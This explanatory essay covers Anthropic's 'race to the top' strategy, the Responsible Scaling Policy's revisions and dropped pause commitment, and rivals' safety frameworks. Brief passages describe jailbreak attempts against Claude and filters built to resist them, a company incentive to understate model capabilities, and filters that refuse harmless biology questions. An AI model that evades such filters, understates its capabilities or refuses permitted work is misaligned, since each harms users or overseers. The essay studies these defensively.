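# Anthropic's "Race to the Top" Strategy for AI Safety

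## What is the race to the top, and how is it supposed to work?

The "race to the top" is a strategy by which Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, hopes to make the whole AI industry safer. Anthropic adopts a safety practice before its competitors do, shows that the practice is commercially workable, and counts on competition for staff, customers and reputation to push them to do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained the idea in several interviews and published a definition of it in November 2026.

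### The cost of going first

The "alignment tax" is the money, time or capability that a developer gives up for safety. Two more months of testing delay sales by two months, and a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons will also block some harmless requests from paying customers. A company that takes such precautions alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. This pressure is greatest at the frontier, among the few companies that build the most capable models. If each of them drops precautions to keep pace with the rest, the result is a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei contrasts this outcome with his own proposal.

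Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board may legally weigh a stated mission against returns to investors. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values.

In 2022, Anthropic had about 50 staff and a working version of Claude, which it held back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo judged that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race Amodei had hoped to avoid setting off began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right to wait, though he was not sure. He compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma,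 in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. He said he wanted to change the incentives until the dilemma went away.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for competition between AI developers. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many developers don't want to slow down, with or without an agreement, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. The race to the top can work whether or not he is right. A rival that is unconcerned about the risks still wants good engineers and large contracts, and the prospect of losing them may change its behavior even if arguments about safety would not.

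### What Anthropic argued in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, an essay dated 8 March 2023, made an earlier and different public case for the company. It does not use the phrase "race to the top", and its main reason for building Claude is access for research.

Anthropic wrote that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, and that finding out requires experiments on large models. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods aren't useful in small models, including debate, in which AI systems argue a question in front of a judge, and Constitutional AI, in which a model grades answers against a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how well a method works as models grow. Anthropic expected that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it.

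A careful developer that builds frontier models may speed up the technology it fears, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far less capable than those at the frontier. Anthropic called this a balancing act and described some of its compromises, such as generally not publishing research that makes models more capable. It also promised "externally legible commitments", which outsiders could check. It would develop models past a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards) only if it could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Six months later, Anthropic turned this promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk.

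How much the company's work would matter depends on how hard safety turns out to be, and here Anthropic declined to guess. It planned for three cases:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the remaining dangers are things like deliberate misuse and widespread automation. Little then hangs on Anthropic. Its research speeds up the good uses of AI, and it may turn to helping policymakers.
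- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility that a large scientific effort can prevent. Anthropic's job is to identify the risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems.
- In the pessimistic scenario, people simply cannot control a system much more intelligent than they are, and so must not build one. Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions can stop the development.

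The company added that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very late, so it should act as if it could be in the pessimistic one.

Two of those three jobs depend on other people, because safe methods spread only if rivals adopt them and an alarm is useless if nobody stops. The essay barely explains why a rival would do either. It comes closest when it remarks in passing that safety research which also makes models more valuable may encourage developers to invest more in safety. That could explain why a competitor would adopt safety measures that pay for themselves, but not ones that lose money.

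Within a month, Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, pointed out that the essay didn't discuss anyone's incentives. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes last updated in April 2023, he wrote that founders, funders and staff would all face enormous incentives to go faster. He also asked whether other labs would take any notice if Anthropic published safety work, and why.

### Why rivals would follow

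Amodei explained the idea in discussing his departure from OpenAI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he said that trying to argue other people out of their vision of a company is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and run a company your own way. If people want to work there and it stays competitive, he argued, others will copy it, and its example will change their behaviour more than any argument from inside. He said it then hardly matters who wins the race, because all the companies have adopted each other's good practices. He also accepted that Anthropic loses an advantage each time rivals copy one of its practices, and then has to come up with another. He said the hope was to "bid up the importance of doing the right thing".

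The often-quoted "gravitational pull" remark comes from *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders that Anthropic filmed after the Nobel prizes of October 2024. Amodei said there that a company that leads the industry and still does things safely exerts a great pull on the others, through regulation, through where people want to work and sometimes through customers. He said the pull comes from showing that a developer can do well on safety "without sacrificing competitiveness", by finding what he called win-wins. The founders' favourite comparison was the seat belt, which one carmaker builds and the rest copy. The comparison fits Amodei's condition because a seat belt adds little to the price of a car.

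In late 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the race to the top means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and then using "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along (Amodei, 2026). He compared these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand and argued that people underrate them because they work without anyone directing them. He rejected the reading that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He granted that the race to the bottom is real too, and that the pull is stronger when Anthropic leads, which also speeds up the field.

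Amodei began his list of channels with published techniques. Anthropic pays to develop a method and publishes it, so rivals pay only to implement it. His usual example is interpretability, the effort to understand what a model is doing by examining its internal workings. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said that the company had kept a team on it for about four years with no commercial return and had published all of the work. It is easier to persuade rivals to adopt Constitutional AI, because it reduces the need for human raters, which they might want regardless of safety. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI's publication of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, was an example of the race to the top, and that Anthropic could learn from the document in turn.

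Karnofsky told Wiblin that a frontier company should look for measures with a very small safety tax and a large benefit, because those are the ones competitors will adopt. One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

Amodei makes his strongest claims about recruitment. AI companies compete hard for a limited number of researchers, some of whom care how their employer behaves. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, he wrote, the other companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail". Two years earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had told a narrower version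 in which X was interpretability and interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere.

This is only Amodei's testimony about his own company's strategy, and he does not say how many recruits passed the message on or name any company that changed course because of it. The interpretability example is also weak because Amodei says in the same interview that he and his collaborators were already doing such work at OpenAI before they left. An interpretability team at a rival is therefore poor evidence of copying unless we know when and why it started.

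The reasons recruits give may also be misleading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to show that they fit its culture, and may cite X for that reason. The company they turned down then gets a false idea of how much X matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the dynamic usually has good effects. But if he is right, part of the pressure rests on a false impression, and a rival could discover this by looking at who actually accepts its offers. This would matter mainly for expensive practices, since a company might adopt a cheap one just to be safe.

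Amodei says customers and the press "sometimes" work in a similar way. One of the founders in the Anthropic conversation reported that customers often say they chose Claude because it is safer, meaning that it doesn't invent facts and is hard to manipulate. Buyers will pay for these product qualities, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would fall mostly on other people, so customer demand looks weak as an incentive for that kind of safety. The press works by embarrassment. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that no company wants to look like the irresponsible one.

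Karnofsky gave Wiblin a precedent for using embarrassment to change how companies behave. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he co-founded, funded campaigns that asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters was often enough to win a pledge, and pledges spread quickly once a few companies had signed. He roughly estimated that companies have kept about half of them, maybe more. He acknowledged that the method works only because the measures cost companies little and do the animals some real good, and that it aims to improve a bad situation rather than fully fix it.

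Public risk analysis creates pressure less directly. When a developer publishes what its models can do and what might go wrong with them, outsiders can use that information, and Amodei expects society's oversight of AI to improve as a result. One of Anthropic's founders said that officials had found "safety" too abstract until the company could point to a specific test whose result decides whether it releases a model. After that, national security experts were willing to help make the test accurate. Public risk analysis would also help in the pessimistic scenario described in 2023, in which Anthropic would need to be believed when it raised the alarm.

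The last step is law, which changes companies' incentives the most. Perrigo reported that Amodei hoped the Responsible Scaling Policy would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. If one company already follows a practice, legislators can see that it is feasible and require it of everyone with less fear of breaking the industry, so careful developers no longer bear the burden alone. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told Perrigo he thought this step could not wait because a voluntary process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Despite his interest in corporate pledges, Karnofsky told Wiblin that he sees no way to get the risk from AI really low without government policy.

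### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would lose $50 million by refusing to match one of Anthropic's practices: $25 million in extra pay to attract engineers who would rather work elsewhere, $15 million in lost contracts and $10 million in damaged goodwill. If the company cares only about money, it will copy the practice if doing so costs less than $50 million.

A duty to publish regular safety reports costs the company $5 million and leaves it $45 million better off overall. Holding back a new model for further testing costs $2 billion in lost business, so pressure from recruits, customers and reporters would have to be forty times as strong before the delay made commercial sense. Publishing a technique can make a safety practice cheaper, but no technique can eliminate the business lost by waiting.

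Much of the $2 billion cost arises only because competitors keep selling while the company waits. If they all waited, customers would have no better product to switch to, and each company would lose less. So the cost of a delay depends on what competitors do, unlike the cost of writing a report.

The example ignores differences between companies. One that sells to hospitals has more to lose from a reputation for carelessness than one whose users want as few restrictions as possible. The $50 million would also vary by practice, since engineers might care a great deal about a delay and hardly at all about a report. A rival can adopt a practice in name only, for a fraction of the price. Some managers will spend more than the calculation justifies because they believe in the danger, as Anthropic's did in 2022. The example also leaves out the law. A statute that imposed the same delay on every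 developer, with a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it, would make refusal more expensive and compliance cheaper.

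## How firmly did the Responsible Scaling Policy bind Anthropic?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to stop training or releasing models if it did not have the right safeguards ready. This is the kind of sacrifice that rivals have least reason to match. Anthropic loosened the policy in stages and removed the promise in February 2026.

### The promise of 2023

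Anthropic built the policy from if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about models that capable.

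Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Mowshowitz quotes this commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic meant the threat of a pause to motivate its own staff first, because a team that wanted to launch the next model would also have to want the safeguards finished. The threat also made the promise more believable to outsiders, since a developer that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to risk delaying its next product. If rivals had copied the promise, as Anthropic hoped, it would also have become easier to keep, because a company loses less by pausing when its competitors pause too.

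Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company's board could amend it. The main penalty for breaking it was that people would be angry and trust the company less.

### Looser terms in 2024 and 2025

Version 1.0 fixed much of Anthropic's model testing in advance. Anthropic had to run set tests at least every three months and leave a sixfold margin for further scaling before a threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 of October 2024 instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds, and doubled the interval to six months. Version 2.0 also replaced the list of particular ASL-3 safeguards with a description of the result they had to achieve. Anthropic argued that fixed tests went out of date and that the three-month schedule rushed its teams. Not every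 change loosened the policy, since version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research.

Anthropic published a review of its own compliance at the same time. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The added flexibility may have been sensible management, but it included an extension of the deadline that Anthropic had missed.

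The escape clause changed more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the two wordings. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to an existing danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

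The first wording describes something like a war, while the second describes an ordinary competitor that is less careful, which is likely in a race between several companies. So from October 2024, the pause commitment already depended on how rivals behaved, although Anthropic put this in a footnote.

In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It said dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. But the old rule had required it to define the next stopping point before its models got close to it.

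Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, when Anthropic first activated ASL-3. The company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. The previous standard had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats its filters than through theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic invited suspicion about its reasons by relaxing the standard just as it had to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate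 safeguards.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

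The new policy has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer with such AI protect its model weights to roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically and publish what it finds. It expects to lead the industry, but does not guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

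Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. But it changed the starting point for future safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't match it, and now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

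Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates, which Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and does not treat as binding. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it. One early goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after being only moderately confident that it would. This is some evidence that a goal can motivate work without a pause commitment, though Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result.

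Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals already pose similar dangers, it must analyse those rivals and describe what it did to encourage regulation. In that case, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of its directors. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide.

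### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains what is left of the duty to wait. It sets out three situations, all of which depend on competitors. Two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
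| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

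Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and can't show that every competitor is careful. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0, expected little from these terms. He regarded them as a signal of intent and thought real coordination would need some other mechanism.

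The rule about better safeguards is the part of the policy closest to a written race to the top. Anthropic limited the rule to measures that are no more burdensome for it than for the competitor, and even then Anthropic does not promise to hold back a model.

The three commitments are unchanged in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic was already free to pause in other circumstances when it added a statement saying so in version 3.1, in April 2026. It now says it "would strongly consider" pausing in such circumstances.

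The definition of a highly capable model changed between versions 3.0 and 3.4. In version 3.0, such a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Under version 3.4, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

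Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding threshold. In Anthropic's example, developers normally increase computing power threefold in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also specified in July that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. It says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. AI could therefore be doing a large share of the research without triggering the duties attached to highly capable models.

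Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold anyway. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's share-offering documents of 10 November, which say that it based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A highly capable model that is about to exist counts as much toward the duty to delay as one that already exists, so whether Anthropic must delay now depends on what it believes about its competitors.

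### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and was glad of it. He thought the old policy required enormous commercial sacrifices for uncertain gains in safety.

Karnofsky argued first that some of the targets were out of reach. The policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models became capable enough, which the company's leaders thought could happen within two years. He saw no way to do that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. RAND describes its own highest standard, Security Level 5, as currently impossible. Karnofsky reported that staff had worked urgently toward ASL-3 because they could achieve it, but that ASL-4 was so daunting and abstract that the urgency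 disappeared.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to understate what its models could do. If it said a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work while its rivals continued. Karnofsky did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Supporters of the change can cite this as an example of the pressure Karnofsky described, while critics can argue that the company removed a threshold as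 its models approached it.

The designers of the early policy imagined that tests would show when a model became dangerous, and that the company could then stop and use the evidence to persuade everyone else. Karnofsky argued that in biology, the tests instead left Anthropic in a "grey zone". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. A company that paused in the grey zone would take on all the disadvantages of pausing with little evidence to show anyone. Karnofsky expected other developers to treat such a pause as an opportunity, and the public to see it as a false alarm.

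That is a good reason to doubt that a pause would have persuaded anyone, but a weaker reason to continue, because in the grey zone the company cannot show that its models are safe. The 2023 policy put the burden of proof on the developer, and Karnofsky largely accepts in his argument that no company will meet that burden alone.

### Was it a broken promise?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic's staff had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses among the Sirens. He said some had told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure their systems against state-backed hackers.

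Mowshowitz reproduces an older exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic can't have read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but it concedes the critics' main point, which is that nobody can know from the policy when Anthropic will stop if the company can move a line whenever it would have to stop there.

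Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong commenter, said Anthropic employees had reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Later, he said, they pointed to the RSP instead, and now Anthropic had backed away from that as well. A commenter called aysja rejected the suggestion that this was normal for a "living document", arguing that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not remove the if-then structure.

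Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly before it had to act on it. But he thinks the company broke a promise people had relied on, and that it should now say it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to doing them. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to answer for having made the promise.

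Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, wrote that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. He also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead".

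Thomas's admission about recruitment matters for the whole strategy because Anthropic counts on job candidates to reward safety practices that require sacrifice. In this case, it gained some of that reward without ever making the largest sacrifice. Candidates may give less weight to the next such promise, whether it comes from Anthropic or another company.

The main reply is that the plan always depended on regulation. Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped that rules companies had already tried would become law. Hubinger said much the same, and concluded that people should now put less faith in these policies because strong regulation had become unlikely. Thomas blamed the failure on changed politics, limited adoption by other companies and the difficulty of setting exact thresholds years ahead.

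This explains why Anthropic's staff could make the promise in good faith without expecting to pause alone, but it doesn't explain the wording. Apart from the exception for an extreme emergency, version 1.0 did not make the pause conditional on new laws or on competitors' agreement. The commenter I.M.J. McInnis added that political will is partly Anthropic's own responsibility. He argued that if competition was forcing the company to give up protections for people, it should have been saying so as loudly as it could.

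### The GovAI comparison and the pause of November 2026

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that the company won't keep.

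The temptation they describe remains in version 3.0, however. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals, although it must now set out the comparison and get approval from its board and the Trust.

They also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that if it admits to such risks in a report, this will draw much less attention than a pause would have. They worry that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding any new transparency. In their view, Anthropic also passed up some easy ways to bind itself, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They think whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors respond.

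They also worried that Anthropic would be judging its own work, because the policy requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Anthropic has since gone beyond this minimum by giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to private data to review the August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but publicly differed from Anthropic in finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

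METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not show most of its reasons, because Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative to avoid helping other developers move faster. Transparency can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic was willing to accept only part of that disadvantage here.

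On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The old commitment covered training as well as release. Because the policy no longer contains a general duty to wait for safeguards, Anthropic can end this pause when it chooses, unless one of the conditions about competitors applies. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. In early December, the announcement was less than a week old, so it was too soon to tell whether the pause would meet his condition.

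## Did other companies copy Anthropic, and which safety costs did they accept?

When Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, it said the RSP had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies and had informed new laws in California, New York and the EU. It also said some companies now had filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. The dates mostly fit this account, but they also fit other explanations, and the practices that spread furthest placed little burden on companies.

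### Frontier safety frameworks

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with a policy of this kind and wrote that many had modelled theirs on the RSP.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to the group's own work in 2023, in which Karnofsky took part, so it did not start with Anthropic alone. If Anthropic had declined, METR could have gone to another company, though it might have waited longer for a volunteer.

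Governments then applied pressure too. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks that February. The deadline explains this timing better than pressure from job candidates or customers, which would be unlikely to move all three companies in the same few weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and its largest rivals, also describes companies as publishing after they signed in Seoul. It adds that the frameworks drew on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security.

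However, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that had published no framework by late 2025 despite their promise to governments. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

OpenAI is the company most likely to have copied Anthropic directly, because it published its own safety framework five months before the Seoul promise. Anthropic's influence on most of the others was probably mainly indirect. By the time of the summit, officials could ask for a kind of document that a leading company had already written and was following.

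Companies that copied Anthropic also made some expensive promises, at least on paper. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, when Anthropic still had its pause commitment. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also scored twelve companies, found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best existing practice in every area would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore have scored much higher by copying practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

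### Rivals' escape clauses

Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that five other companies published frameworks allowing some comparison with competitors' models over the next six months: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in February 2025, and OpenAI in April. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision.

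OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's clause at the time. OpenAI was also more open about its clause, which it mentioned in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), while Anthropic had put its version in a footnote.

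Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. It removed that line in September 2025, but it can still lower its security for a model if less protected models that are at least as capable are already available to the public. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold until it found adequate safeguards. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model might not count if a rival had an equally dangerous one. Microsoft and Amazon said only that they consider how much a model helps beyond what is already available.

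These companies may not have copied Anthropic. METR had suggested an escape clause in its original 2023 proposal, and any company afraid of losing ground could have thought of one itself. Either way, rivals' frameworks now shared the RSP's structure and its main weakness.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can use such clauses safely. A developer would have to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well the competitor guards it. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it could not establish whether even its own model had crossed a threshold. Some dangers also grow with the number of users, so a second unguarded model adds harm even if the first is just as dangerous. A single careless release could prompt several companies to relax their safeguards at once, or they could relax them in steps too small for anyone to notice. Williams and colleagues point out that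 an aviation company could hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### Filters against biological weapons

Running a filter on every conversation costs far more than writing a policy document. To build its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote rules defining allowed and disallowed content and used a model to generate examples of both. It then trained smaller models on those examples to screen users' prompts and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges.

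In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that their filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick Claude from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The filters also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A competitor that left out the filters could have charged less or kept the savings as profit.

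The classifiers soon needed much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a lightweight first check that reads the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing power. This system used about a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline, which ran a full classifier on every exchange. It refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Anthropic published both papers, so rivals could use the more efficient method too.

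Biologists bear a heavier burden than averages across all users show, though. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports how often models answer harmless biology questions, including some close to dangerous subjects. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of them in October and 57% in early November. Even after the improvement, a researcher asking such questions would have had good reason to try a competitor.

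Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required models that were hard to trick. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide who deserved an exemption and get partner companies to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public company-wide goal made it easier to get their help. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Still, this is good evidence that a voluntary policy can make the company that wrote it put a lot of work into a safeguard. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs".

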